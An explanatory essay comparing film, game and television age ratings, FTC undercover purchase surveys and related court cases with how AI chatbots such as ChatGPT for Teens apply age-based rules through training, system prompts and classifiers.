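# What film, game and television ratings teach about AI models that behave differently by age

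## What content ratings are and how an AI model can behave differently by age

A content rating is a label on a film, game or television program that gives the age it is judged suitable for. It often comes with a short reason, such as "strong violence", called a content descriptor. American film studios have run a rating system since 1968. AI companies are now trying something similar with chatbots. If a service classifies a user as 14, it can refuse a request it would grant to an adult, or answer it differently.

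Many children use AI chatbots, although the most popular ones officially require users to be at least 13. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a census by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, is based on a March 2026 poll of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. It found that 67 percent had used an AI chatbot, including 58 percent of those aged 9 to 12, 71 percent of those aged 13 to 15, and 77 percent of those aged 16 and 17. A separate survey of 1,211 children, reported in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), found a lower figure of nearly half for 9- to 12-year-olds, perhaps because some of its questions were about free time and so left out schoolwork. In that survey, 36 percent of 9-year-olds had used one.

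### The parts of a rating regime

Any rating system needs criteria for what suits each age, a rater who applies them, and a label that shows the public the result. It also needs a gate, which is the person or mechanism that stops a child at the point of access, and a way to complain or appeal.

The Classification and Rating Administration, a division of the big studios' trade body, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), rates American films G, PG, PG-13, R or NC-17. It rates around 700 films a year, according to NBC DFW. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) rates films and videos in the UK on a scale from U to 18.

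Games have two large rating systems. The American industry's system is the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), a nonprofit founded in 1994, according to the Entertainment Software Association's *Parent Controls*. Its categories run from Everyone through Teen (13 and up) to Adults Only. Pan European Game Information (PEGI) started in 2003 and now covers 40 countries, according to Better Internet for Kids' *About our SID activities*. It prints an age on the box: 3, 7, 12, 16 or 18.

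American television differs from the other systems because the networks rate their own programs. Their scale, the TV Parental Guidelines, runs from TV-Y to TV-MA, with added letters for content such as violence and language. If several viewers complain about a rating, the chairman of the TV Parental Guidelines Monitoring Board can call a review, where the network can explain its decision. Parents can enforce the ratings at home with the V-chip, a piece of hardware that blocks nothing until they program it. The Congressional Research Service's *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* (2011) explains that every new set of 13 inches or more sold in the US since January 2000 has had to contain the chip, which reads a code in the signal and blocks programs with ratings a parent has ruled out.

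### One film, two countries

*The King's Speech*, the 2010 drama about George VI and the therapist who treated his stammer, went through all five parts in Britain and in the United States, with different results. The problem was two scenes in which the therapist goads the king into bursts of swearing. MovieWeb's *The King's Speech Gets a PG-13 Edit* counted fifteen uses of the F-word.

Both countries had criteria for that. The British guideline for a 12A, the cinema category for ages 12 and up, said that strong language "must be infrequent". The American criteria depend more on a count. The Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), which are later than the rules in force when the film came out, require at least a PG-13 for a single F-word used as an expletive. That rating strongly cautions parents of children under 13. A second F-word requires an R. The raters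 can still choose PG-13 if two-thirds of them vote that most American parents would accept that rating because of the context, and the association's current guide for parents, *Common Descriptor Elements*, says a PG-13 film may occasionally contain one or two more.

The American raters are parents who must have a child between 5 and 15 when they join. They can have no other tie to the entertainment business and serve for up to seven years, usually anonymously. They watch the whole film, fill in a preliminary ballot, discuss it and agree on a rating. Their job is to predict what most American parents would think, which may differ from their own view. The BBFC tests its criteria against public opinion more directly. It consulted 12,000 people before rewriting them, according to its *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences* (2024).

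*The King's Speech* was rated R "for some language" in the United States and 15 in Britain. An American theater would turn away anyone under 17 who came without a parent or adult guardian, while a British cinema would turn away anyone under 15, even with an adult.

The distributors appealed in both countries. In Britain, the president and director of the BBFC reviewed the decision and noted that the king's swearing was not aggressive or aimed at anyone. They relied on a clause in the guidelines against reading the criteria too literally where the outcome would "confound audience expectations". The film became a 12A, with the label "Contains strong language in a speech therapy context". Under the BBFC's *12A/12* guide, children under 12 can see a 12A film with an adult, and anyone 12 or over can go alone. The American appeal failed, as Le Tellier (2010) reported in *The MPAA makes good on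 'Blue Valentine'*. The American appeals board, which consists mostly of people from studios and theater companies, may overturn a rating only if it is "clearly erroneous". An American 16-year-old therefore needed a parent to see a film that a British 12-year-old could see alone.

The American distributor, the Weinstein Company, then muted the swearing, and the raters gave the new version a PG-13 "for language". Under the association's rules, a different cut needs its own rating, and every copy shown has to be identical to the one the raters saw. The old version normally has to be out of theaters for 90 days before a differently rated one arrives, so that parents don't confuse the two. The association and the theater owners waived the wait after the company promised advertising that would make the change clear, according to *MPAA awards PG-13 rating to alternative version of 'The King's Speech'*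 (Sperling, 2011). The PG-13 cut replaced the original on April 1, on 1,000 screens, the Associated Press (2011) reported.

### How one chatbot can answer two users differently

A chatbot is an app built around a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Two users of the same chatbot often reach the same model, but the text given to the model and the software around it differ. A developer who wants a 14-year-old to get different answers can make changes in several places.

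Training is the earliest stage at which developers can make a model behave differently by age. They train the model on an enormous body of text, then adjust it with examples of good replies and with scores for the replies it produces. This adjustment can include conversations marked as coming from a minor, with high scores for replies that tell a minor what the company wants them to be told. Many companies set out what they want in a model specification, a statement of how the model should behave. After this training, the model tends to respond differently to minors, but only when something in the text indicates the user's age.

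A service can use hidden instructions to make a model behave differently by age. Before the user's first message, the service inserts a passage called a system prompt, which the user doesn't normally see. For a teenager, the prompt might state that the user is between 13 and 17 and that the model should decline romantic role-play. A company can rewrite the prompt in an afternoon without retraining the model. But the model processes the prompt as text, along with everything the user types, and a persistent user can sometimes steer the model away from its instructions.

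Classifiers are harder for users to argue their way past. A classifier is a separate program that sorts text into categories such as "self-harm". One can check the user's message before it reaches the model, and another can check the model's reply before the user sees it. Suppose the second gives a reply a score of 0.6 for sexual content. If the company has set the threshold at 0.8 for adults and 0.4 for teenagers, the adult sees the reply and the teenager doesn't. The service can show a prepared answer instead, or in some cases alert a parent. A lower threshold also blocks more harmless text, such as a sensible answer about contraception.

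Ordinary software can switch some features on or off, such as voice, image generation, late-night use, or memory of earlier conversations, without guessing what a sentence means.

The layers overlap. Suppose a 15-year-old and a 30-year-old both ask a chatbot to play a jealous boyfriend. The model writes the scene for the adult. The incoming classifier may flag the teenager's request. If it doesn't, the hidden instruction should lead the model to decline, and training makes the model more likely to follow that instruction. If the model plays along anyway, the outgoing classifier may catch the reply, and if memory is off, the scene won't resume in a later chat. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, launched in August 2026, uses layers like these. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features rather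 than a separate model. None of these layers protects a 15-year-old whom the service has mistaken for an adult.

### Where a chatbot stops resembling a film

A chatbot's teen mode is the set of settings, instructions and filters it applies to users it classifies as 13 to 17. Its parts roughly correspond to those of a film rating system. The specification contains the criteria, and an age check controls access. But the rater is software, usually from the same company whose software wrote the material, and it has to rate each reply as the chatbot generates it.

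Film raters see the finished film before they rate it, but no one can review everything a chatbot will say, because it writes each reply on request. ChatGPT alone had more than a billion weekly users in September 2026, by OpenAI's count. An outside tester can only sample the replies, as the institute did with more than 4,000 prompts. The Motion Picture Association (MPA) made a similar distinction in *Meta Agrees to MPA's Limits on "PG-13" References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026), which announced the end of a dispute over Instagram's use of the PG-13 label. The association stressed that its raters review professionally made films and do not rate users' posts.

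A milder form of this problem arose in games once players could talk to strangers online. The ESRB covers it with a "Users Interact" notice that doesn't affect the age category (*Ratings Guide*). PEGI instead added communication features to its age-rating criteria for games submitted from June 2026, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026).

A model's replies also vary by chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get a careful answer one time and a careless one another time. The muted *King's Speech*, by contrast, went silent at the same moments in every theater. Because a model's replies vary, it may follow a rule only some of the time, and even a low failure rate makes a bad reply likely over enough questions. If 1 reply in 100 breaks the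 rule and the failures are independent, a teenager who asks 200 questions covered by the rule has a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, about 87 percent, of getting at least one bad reply. Real failures probably cluster around certain topics and phrasings, which would make that figure too high for some teenagers and too low for others.

People could argue about the film's rating because those theaters were open to the public and they had all seen the same scenes. A chatbot's reply usually has one reader. In the census, 17 percent of the young chatbot users said a chatbot had told or shown them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age, and only a third of that group had told a trusted adult. A complaints system that relies on parents noticing would miss most of these cases.

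A company can also change the model, the hidden instructions or the thresholds overnight for all users, without telling them. This lets it correct a fault everywhere at once, which no film distributor can do with prints already in theaters. But the Youth AI Safety Institute gave ChatGPT the same prompts before and after the August launch and found that some protections had become worse.

Probably the most important difference is that a chatbot can build on what a child has told it. The model predicts its next words from text that includes everything said so far in the conversation, and a memory feature can carry some of that over to another day. In the Common Sense Media census, 37 percent of young AI users had discussed their feelings or personal problems with an AI, and a quarter of that group said they sometimes feel it understands them better than most people do. A film can upset a grieving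 child, but it can't detect the grief and return to it. What a child has said could also help a chatbot recognize a crisis, or a user who has mentioned being 13. But a system whose behavior depends on earlier conversations is harder to check from outside. The institute's testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert reached the parent. Alerts came only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations.

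## Deciding who writes and enforces the rules: industry, government or both

Nearly everyone who had a say in the American rating of *The King's Speech* worked in the film industry or for its trade body, and no law required the distributor to get a rating or theaters to enforce it. This is self-regulation, in which an industry writes and enforces its own rules without being legally required to. Under co-regulation, an industry body applies the rules and the state requires, approves or backs them. Under statutory classification, a law requires a rating for each work and makes it an offence to supply the work in breach of that rating.

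Chatbot developers mostly write and apply their own rules for teenagers, although lawmakers have started to add requirements. American media offer unusually good evidence on how well one part of self-regulation, enforcement by sellers, can work. For twelve years, a government agency sent teenagers alone into shops and theaters to see whether staff would stop them from buying entertainment rated for older people.

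### How American industries came to rate themselves

The film ratings date from November 1968. The studios' old production code, which applied one standard of decency to every film, had weakened, and cities such as Dallas were writing their own age rules. Ratings let the studios make films for adults and still show them nationwide without a dispute in every town. The studios' association requires its members to submit every film they release in American theaters, according to its rules as quoted by the website Mormonr. Independent producers can release films without a rating, but many theaters won't show them.

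The game industry acted under more direct pressure. In December 1993 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held hearings on violent games such as *Mortal Kombat* and threatened to create a federal rating body if publishers didn't set up their own. The publishers founded the ESRB the next year, but it had no system of fines or other sanctions until 2000, according to the ESRB's *Our History*.

The large fines came after two scandals. In 2005 players unlocked a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, and in 2006 the board raised the rating of *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion* from Teen to Mature after its release. Legislators were already trying to control game sales. The board's president, Patricia Vance, told a congressional subcommittee that publishers who hid content would soon face fines of up to $1 million, as GamesIndustry.biz reported in *ESRB promises heavy fines for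 publisher nondisclosure*.

The board needs that threat because it depends on what publishers disclose. ESRB's *Ratings Process* explains that the publisher of a boxed game fills in a questionnaire and sends a video that includes the most extreme content. At least three trained raters watch the video and recommend a rating. For a game sold only as a download, the developer's answers to a questionnaire produce the rating automatically, and the board can test the game after release and correct the label. It is unknown whether any publisher has paid close to $1 million. *Loot box disclosure fines are a joke*, a GamesIndustry.biz article, reports that the board confirmed it has fined companies for incomplete disclosure but would not discuss the amounts.

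Television was the last of the three industries to adopt ratings, and it did so under pressure from Congress. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 gave the industry a year to produce acceptable ratings. If it failed, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, could draw up a system itself (FCC, 2026). But the threat was limited, because the committee that settled the bill's text wrote that the FCC could not require anyone to adopt its system, according to *TV Ratings System and the Oversight Monitoring Board* (2026), a joint filing by the film, broadcasting and cable trade bodies (the Motion Picture Association, NAB and NCTA). The industry modeled its scale on the film ratings and added content descriptors after advocacy groups and policymakers responded to the first version. The FCC approved the system in March 1998.

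That approval brings the television ratings close to co-regulation, but enforcement remains light. The monitoring board reviews complaints and, since 2020, has also run spot checks, which lead to about two changed ratings or descriptors a year. Its latest annual report recorded only about a dozen relevant messages from the public, according to the FCC. Such low numbers could mean the ratings are accurate, or that few viewers know the board exists.

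### Ratings with the law behind them

Home video led Britain to enforce ratings through criminal law. The film industry founded the BBFC in 1912, and it rated films for cinemas, though the local councils that license cinemas could overrule it and still can. Nobody had to rate the cassettes that people rented in the early 1980s, and newspapers campaigned against gory titles they called "video nasties". The Video Recordings Act 1984 made it an offence to supply a video without a required rating, or to supply a rated video to a child below the age on its label. The government designated the BBFC to rate videos, so a private body funded by distributors' fees decides the ratings that the criminal law enforces.

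PEGI, the European game rating system, has legal force in some countries and not in others. Publishers answer a questionnaire and administrators check the answers. PEGI can fine publishers that break its code, but penalties for shops depend on national law. In Britain, selling a game rated 12, 16 or 18 to a younger child has been an offence since 2012. The fines on publishers can be tiny. PEGI fined Activision Blizzard 0.00007 percent of one year's earnings, or 70 cents per million dollars, for not disclosing loot boxes, which are paid items with random contents, according to PC Gamer's *Activision Blizzard fined 0.00007% of one year's earnings*.

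Germany began with self-regulation and later backed it with law. The game industry set up a rating body, the USK, in 1994. In 2002, weeks after a school shooting in Erfurt, parliament passed a youth protection law that made the USK's ratings binding on shops. The industry still funds the USK, but a representative of the state youth authorities takes part in its decisions and issues the ratings.

The Australian government does the rating itself. Its Classification Board applies criteria from a 1995 act and a national code, and a separate Review Board can reconsider the result. States and territories punish breaches. Even this system has had to hand some ratings work to software. Australian Classification's *Making a rating* lists "approved classification tools", which apply logical rules and algorithms, alongside the two boards.

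| System | Who pays the rater | Who can reopen a rating | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPA films, US | Distributors, through fees | An appeals board, mostly from studios and theaters | Loss of the rating; no legal penalty for a theater |
| ESRB games, US | Publishers, through fees | The publisher, by changing the game and resubmitting it | Up to $1 million for hiding content; no legal penalty for a shop |
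| TV Parental Guidelines, US | Networks, which employ their own raters | The network, sometimes after pressure from the monitoring board | No fine |
| BBFC videos, UK | Distributors, through fees | An independent appeals committee | Up to two years in prison for supplying an unrated video, or six months for supplying a rated one to a child who is too young |
| PEGI games, Europe | Publishers, through fees | PEGI's complaints board | Up to €500,000 for a publisher; national law decides for shops |
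| USK games, Germany | Publishers, through fees | State youth authorities | Up to €50,000 for a shop |
| Classification Board, Australia | Applicants, through fees | The Review Board | Fines or prison, depending on the state |

Companies pay to have their own works rated in all of these systems, including Australia's. The systems differ more in whom they can penalize. The American game board can punish a publisher that lies to it but cannot fine a shop clerk who sells to a 14-year-old, while British, German and Australian law can penalize the shop.

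### What happened when teenagers tried to buy

In June 1999 President Clinton asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to study the marketing of violent entertainment to children, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Goes Undercover to Study Ratings Enforcement by Entertainment Industry* (2013). The FTC's first report, in 2000, included an undercover test, and the agency repeated the test seven times.

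A contractor recruited 13- to 16-year-olds across the country. The FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009) describes how that year's round worked. Parents drove the teenagers to a store or theater and stayed out of the transaction. Each teenager tried to buy a listed title, such as *Grand Theft Auto IV*, or a ticket to an R-rated film. If the clerk refused, the teenager had to buy something else so that a receipt proved the visit. The teenagers made 1,250 visits that spring, 250 for each kind of product.

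The series covers games rated M, for Mature, which the ESRB considers suitable from age 17. It also covers R-rated films, both on DVD and in theaters, and music CDs with the record industry's Parental Advisory Label for explicit content. The figures are the percentage of attempts in which the teenager was able to buy the product or ticket.

| Survey | M-rated games | R-rated tickets | R-rated DVDs | Labeled CDs |
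|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85 | 46 | not tested | 85 |
| 2001 | 78 | 48 | not tested | 90 |
| 2003 | 69 | 36 | 81 | 83 |
| 2006 | 42 | 39 | 71 | 76 |
| 2008 | 20 | 35 | 47 | 56 |
| 2009 | 20 | 28 | 54 | 72 |
| 2010 | 13 | 33 | 38 | 64 |
| 2012 | 13 | 24 | 30 | 47 |

Game shops started with the worst record, tied with music sellers, and ended with the best. Theaters started better and improved slowly. CD sellers did well in 2008, got much worse the next year, and first turned away more than half the teenagers in 2012, when the FTC ran its last survey in the series. With about 250 attempts per product, chance alone could move a figure by five or six percentage points, so the fluctuation in theater ticket sales between 2008 and 2010 may mean little.

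The fall in game sales from 42 to 20 percent overstates the change in clerks' behavior because the FTC also changed which stores it sampled. Until 2006, the teenagers went to the nearest store. From 2008, the FTC divided the visits among chains by market share, and its 2008 breakdown (FTC, 2008) lists every attempt to buy a game under one of eight named chains, so small shops had dropped out of the games sample. In the 2006 survey, 100 of the 406 stores were local or regional sellers. The FTC found that these stores sold games to 63 percent of the teenagers who tried to buy them, compared with 35 percent at national sellers. A like-for-like comparison would therefore show a fall closer to 35 to 20 percent, and the new sampling could account for about a third of the apparent drop. The later surveys also don't show whether independent game shops improved.

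### Why game shops did better

Large chains can train staff and program their tills, which probably explains the gap between large and small sellers in 2006. But those advantages don't explain why the same chain treated products so differently. In 2012, according to the FTC, Target refused all 37 teenagers who tried to buy an M-rated game but sold R-rated DVDs to 51 percent of those who tried to buy one, though both ratings draw the line at 17. In the 2010 survey, Best Buy sold games to 16 percent, R-rated DVDs to 32 percent and labeled CDs to 59 percent. Seller size doesn't fully explain the theater results either. Without the smaller circuits that the FTC grouped as "other" that year, the share of teenagers who got a ticket falls from 33 to about 28 percent, still twice the figure for games.

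In 2009, clerks asked the age of 80 percent of the teenagers who tried to buy a game, and 80 percent left without it. The two figures were 70 and 72 percent for theater tickets, 46 and 46 for R-rated DVDs, and 29 and 28 for labeled CDs. These totals don't show what happened to each teenager, but the close match suggests that clerks who asked nearly always refused the sale, and that refusal rates differed between industries almost entirely because of how often clerks asked. In 2000, only 15 percent of game clerks asked.

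Game retailers used both store policies and till prompts to get clerks to check ages. All eight that the FTC contacted in 2009 had a policy against selling M-rated games to children under 17, and at seven of them the till prompted the cashier to ask for photo identification. Only three of the seven big DVD sellers had a comparable policy. Such measures weren't always enough, though. Kmart and Borders both had rules against selling CDs with an explicit-content label to under-17s, and Kmart's tills prompted for identification, yet Kmart sold them to 67 percent of the teenagers and Borders to 71 percent, compared with 72 percent overall. This may be partly because the music label doesn't name an age.

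The game industry also checked on its own retailers. In 2006 the ESRB and large chains with more than 20,000 stores between them formed the ESRB Retail Council, whose members agreed to two undercover audits a year and to staff training. The ESRB later gave the council part of the credit for the 87 percent refusal rate. That seems fair for the later improvement, especially since the same stores had no such audits for DVDs and did worse with them. But the council can't have been the main cause of the whole decline, because sales had already fallen from 85 to 42 percent by the survey that ended in January 2006. Membership didn't guarantee results either, as Toys "R" Us belonged to the council in 2009 and still sold games to 44 percent of the teenagers.

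Publicity probably helped in some cases. The FTC published results by chain, which the council doesn't do for its audits of retailers' websites. ESRB's *ERC Code* (2019) provides for releasing those results to the public only in total and without names. After the FTC singled out Toys "R" Us in 2009, its sales to teenagers fell to 10 percent in the next survey. Kerasotes Theaters sold tickets to 12 of 15 teenagers in 2008, the worst record of any theater chain, and to 1 of 15 a year later. The samples were small, but luck alone is unlikely to explain that drop. The FTC also published Target's poor DVD record in 2008, but that record barely changed for two more surveys. The reports may have mattered most at the start. Leibowitz, in *Statement of Chairman Leibowitz on the Commission's Sixth Follow-up Report*, recalled that the first one had disturbed even executives at the companies it described.

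Games also faced the threat of law throughout. California passed a law in 2005 against selling violent games to minors, and the industry fought it up to the Supreme Court. In April 2011, while the case was pending, the Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), which represents game and DVD retailers, cited the newest FTC figures as proof that there was "no need for punitive government regulation". Retailers plainly understood that good results helped their case against regulation. The court struck the law down that June. If fear of the law had been the only reason clerks checked ages, sales to minors should then have risen, but they stayed at 13 percent in 2012. A later bill in Congress still proposed fines of up to $5,000 per sale, according to GamesRadar's *Bill would legally enforce ESRB ratings*. ESRB's *UPDATE Fall 2019* reported that the industry's own audit still showed stores enforcing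 their policies 86 percent of the time. The industry's November 2008 audit had matched the FTC's figure exactly, which is some reason to trust the 2019 result.

Most likely, the threat of legislation led the game industry to act, and store policies, till prompts and audits then got cashiers to enforce the ratings routinely. The surveys can't separate the effects of those measures because the same chains adopted them within a few years of each other.

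### What the surveys missed

A teenager who was refused a game at the till may still have played it, because parents or older siblings could buy it and friends could lend it. The FTC found in 2009 that buying online was easier. All six retail websites it examined let customers buy an M-rated game with a gift card, which anyone could get for cash. Three of the sites asked buyers to confirm they were 17 or older, but nothing stopped a child from lying. Most mobile games at the time had no ESRB rating.

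Film studios also got around the rating system by releasing "unrated" DVDs of films that had played in theaters with an R, sometimes restoring scenes they had cut to get that rating. Among the twelve top-selling violent films that came out in both versions in 2007, the unrated DVD outsold the rated one by about eight to one on average. A rating system can therefore be strict with the versions it covers and still miss most sales. The studios' association responded by requiring packaging to disclose the original rating, but it didn't make studios submit the unrated version for a rating.

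The Parents Television Council, a campaign group, sent its own young shoppers into stores to test compliance with ESRB ratings and called the results "abysmal", according to GamesRadar's *Parents TV Council criticizes 'abysmal' ESRB retail compliance*. The ESRB replied that the council's tests were not comparable with the FTC's but still showed an improvement.

No comparable national series of test purchases seems to exist for Britain, Germany or Australia, so it is unclear whether a 13 percent failure rate under self-regulation is better or worse than what criminal penalties achieve. Britain had a chance to test the effect of penalties in 2009, when officials discovered that the government had never notified the European Commission of the Video Recordings Act, as European law required. Prosecutions stopped until Parliament passed the act again in January 2010. Test purchases in those months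 would have shown how much the penalties reduced sales to underage buyers.

The FTC preferred self-regulation for a practical reason and also "in light of First Amendment considerations", meaning the American protection of free speech. A country without that constraint could see the same figures and reasonably choose a law.

### A film-style rating body for AI

An article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, proposes that the AI industry respond to the spread of state chatbot laws by copying the film studios. In the 1960s, local standards made national distribution risky, so the studios adopted one voluntary label. State chatbot laws could create a similar problem. Two states might both require "factually accurate" companions for children but disagree about the right answer to a question on sexual identity, faith or politics. Large companies could afford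 to build a version for each state, but a start-up might not.

Under the proposal, developers could submit their models to an independent evaluator, which would test them against published criteria and award labels such as "child-safe" or "mental-health appropriate". State attorneys general would watch the rating body and could use existing laws against deceptive business practices to sue a company that misused a label. Federal agencies could suggest what developers should disclose without dictating how.

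Some of the conditions that helped game ratings are already in place. Legislators are threatening to act, and in several states they have. Outside groups test chatbots and publish results for named products, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did with ChatGPT for Teens. But according to the FTC, effective self-regulation also requires an industry code, a way to monitor compliance, and sanctions for breaking the code. Each AI developer has its own model specification, but the industry has no equivalent of the ESRB to fine developers that ignore theirs.

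The proposal leaves open who would pay the evaluators. Fees from the companies under review don't necessarily compromise a rater, since they also fund the BBFC and the USK. The greater danger is that developers could pick the most lenient of several evaluators, much as bond issuers shopped among credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. American film studios have no rival board to turn to when they dislike a rating. A single AI evaluator would also prevent such shopping, but it could become a gatekeeper for the largest companies, a risk the article acknowledges. The cost would also recur, because an evaluator would have to retest a chatbot after every significant change.

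To guard against capture, the article suggests a council of developers, regulators, consumer groups and academics serving staggered terms. It cites the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and divides its votes among industry, environmental and community chambers that must all agree. The television board shows why such a balance matters, since by the FCC's count half of its 16 listed members are media companies and another four are trade associations those companies fund.

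Broadening the board's membership wouldn't end the dispute over who controls the criteria. In April 2026 the FCC asked whether children's programs with transgender or non-binary themes should have different ratings or new labels. The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, told the agency that industry insiders and progressive groups dominated the board (EPPC, 2026). The industry's joint filing argued that the FCC's power to set ratings had lapsed in 1998, and the advocacy group Free Press warned that government control would chill speech. Sixty-eight House members also denied that the FCC had the authority (Winslow, 2026, *House Dems 'Strongly Oppose' FCC Attempts to 'Censor' Transgender Content*). The next month 47 others urged the agency to require the labels (Winslow, 2026, *House Republicans Urge FCC to Require Create LGBTQ+ Content Labels*). In September the FCC's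 chairman was still attacking the first group's position (Jacobson, 2026, *Carr Slams D.C. Democrats Over TV Gender Identity Concerns*).

The 1996 act had excluded ratings based on political or religious content, but the dispute arose anyway. A body that decided what a chatbot may tell a 13-year-old about gender would face the same pressure, and probably more, because children can ask a chatbot about it directly.

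A harder problem is that AI chatbots have no separate retailer to enforce age limits. A game publisher makes the product, the ESRB rates it, and a retailer decides whether to sell it to a teenager. The retailer sells thousands of other things and loses little by refusing. Retailers could also refuse to stock unrated games, which helps explain why almost every game on American shelves had a rating although no law required one. An AI company builds the chatbot, writes the standards, checks the user's age and serves the replies. If it turns away a 15-year-old or makes the product duller for that user, it bears the whole loss.

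App stores are the closest equivalent to a shop between a chatbot's maker and its users. Google Play has required developers to complete an age-rating questionnaire since 2015, and its North American users see the resulting ESRB rating on every app. Google and Apple could in principle refuse a chatbot that lacked an independent test of its teen mode. They already have the accounts, the payment systems and, on many family devices, a parent's settings. But anyone can open a chatbot in a web browser instead, which would leave a gap much like the one gift cards opened in 2009. Google also makes its own chatbot, so it would be judging its competitors.

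Even with a gate in place, the film model would provide only part of what a teen mode needs. In the Entertainment Software Association's *Safer Internet Day Inside the Entertainment Software Rating Board with Patricia Vance*, Vance was asked how the ESRB makes games safe for younger players, and she answered that it doesn't. The board's job is to tell parents what a game contains, and developers remain free to make the game they want. Parents can use that information to refuse a particular game, but parents who have agreed to a chatbot need to know how it will answer questions that neither they nor their child has thought of yet. An evaluator could vouch for that only if it also set minimum rules for the chatbot's behavior, and it would then be doing a regulator's job without a regulator's powers.

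## Knowing what the law allows and requires for chatbots and minors

American states have begun to set minimum rules for chatbots by law, giving regulators powers that a private evaluator would lack. But the First Amendment limits how any American government can regulate speech, including speech to children. Two Supreme Court decisions set much of that limit. In 2011 the court struck down California's ban on selling violent games to minors, and in 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Individual clauses of a chatbot law can resemble either the California ban or the Texas law.

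### Violent games and pornography sites

California's game law fined sellers up to $1,000 for selling or renting a violent game to anyone under 18. It applied to games in which a player could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault a human figure. The violence also had to appeal to minors' morbid interest, offend community standards of what is suitable for minors, and leave the game without serious value for them. The legislature adapted that test from the law on sexual material. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court had let states stop shops from selling sexual magazines to minors, even if adults could buy them.

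In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, refused to extend that exception to violence. He reasoned that games communicate ideas as books and films do, and that the player's control over the plot doesn't change that. He also found that the country had no tradition of keeping depictions of violence from children, who grow up on Grimms' fairy tales. California's law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires that a law serve a compelling interest and be narrowly drawn to serve it. The state couldn't show that violent games harmed minors. Its studies found small correlations, and a psychologist it relied on had found similar effects from cartoons. The law also didn't restrict violent books or films.

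Voluntary ratings weakened California's case further. Scalia cited the FTC's finding that the game industry did better than the film and music industries at keeping adult-rated products from children, and concluded that closing the "remaining modest gap" in parents' control was hardly a compelling interest. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, argued the opposite from the same undercover survey, in which a fifth of the teenagers had still managed to buy a game. By the same reasoning, if a chatbot company's voluntary teen mode works well, a state will find it harder to show that a law is necessary. Test results that show failures, like the missing parent alerts in ChatGPT for Teens, would help the state.

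Two of the justices who voted against California did so on narrower grounds. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, found the law too vague for sellers to know which games it covered, but thought that playing a violent game might be very different from reading a violent book. Alito warned against assuming that a new technology works like an old one, and a state could now make the same argument about chatbots.

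The Texas law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* covers websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law's age checks by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that minors have no right to material that is obscene for them, so a state may keep it from them, and that this power includes the ordinary step of asking for proof of age. He found the burden on adults only incidental, so the law had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening much more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, wanted strict scrutiny because adults have a full right to see the material.

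The lighter test therefore depended on what content the age check restricted. A state can't assume that the same test applies to an age check for a chatbot that mostly helps with homework.

### Which precedent fits a chatbot

A ban on sexually explicit chat with minors is close to the Texas case. A ban on giving a teenager opinions looks more like *Brown*, since American law has never treated opinions as unfit for minors. Requiring a notice that the user is talking to software raises fewer problems, because courts usually give governments more room to make businesses disclose plain facts.

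States can also argue that these laws regulate the design of a product rather than speech. A mother sued the companion service Character.AI in federal court in Florida over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, the judge declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. But even if a chatbot has no free speech rights, its users have a right to receive information, and the company makes choices about what the model should output. No court appears to have ruled yet on a state law about chatbots and minors, so the closest guidance comes from cases about app stores and social media.

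The Texas App Store Accountability Act requires app stores to verify ages, obtain a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, and display age ratings. Judge Robert Pitman blocked it in December 2025. He compared the law to making every bookstore check each customer's age at the door and get a parent's consent before a teenager could enter (quoted in Fox Rothschild, *Texas federal court enjoins Texas App Store Accountability Act*, 2025).

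Six months later, the Fifth Circuit, the region's appeals court, disagreed and let Texas enforce the law while the appeal continued (*Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton*, 2026). The judges reasoned that an app listing proposes a commercial transaction even when the app is free, because users provide their data in exchange. On that view, the law faces intermediate scrutiny at most. The Supreme Court declined to intervene on July 6, in one sentence, according to WLF's *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Paxton* (2026), a notice from a legal foundation that had backed the challengers. CCIA (2026), the technology trade body that brought one of the two suits, expected an expedited hearing in August.

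The law professor Eric Goldman opposes all such age checks. In *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things*, he points out that many free apps collect no data, and that the Supreme Court had tied its less strict test to material that is obscene for minors. The second objection seems strong, because the Texas act covers Bible apps as well as pornography. Even if the Fifth Circuit's reasoning survives, it would apply better to a chatbot's download page than to its conversations, which mostly don't propose a sale. Apple and Google complied immediately after the ruling, and Goldman doubts they would remove the checks if the law were struck down.

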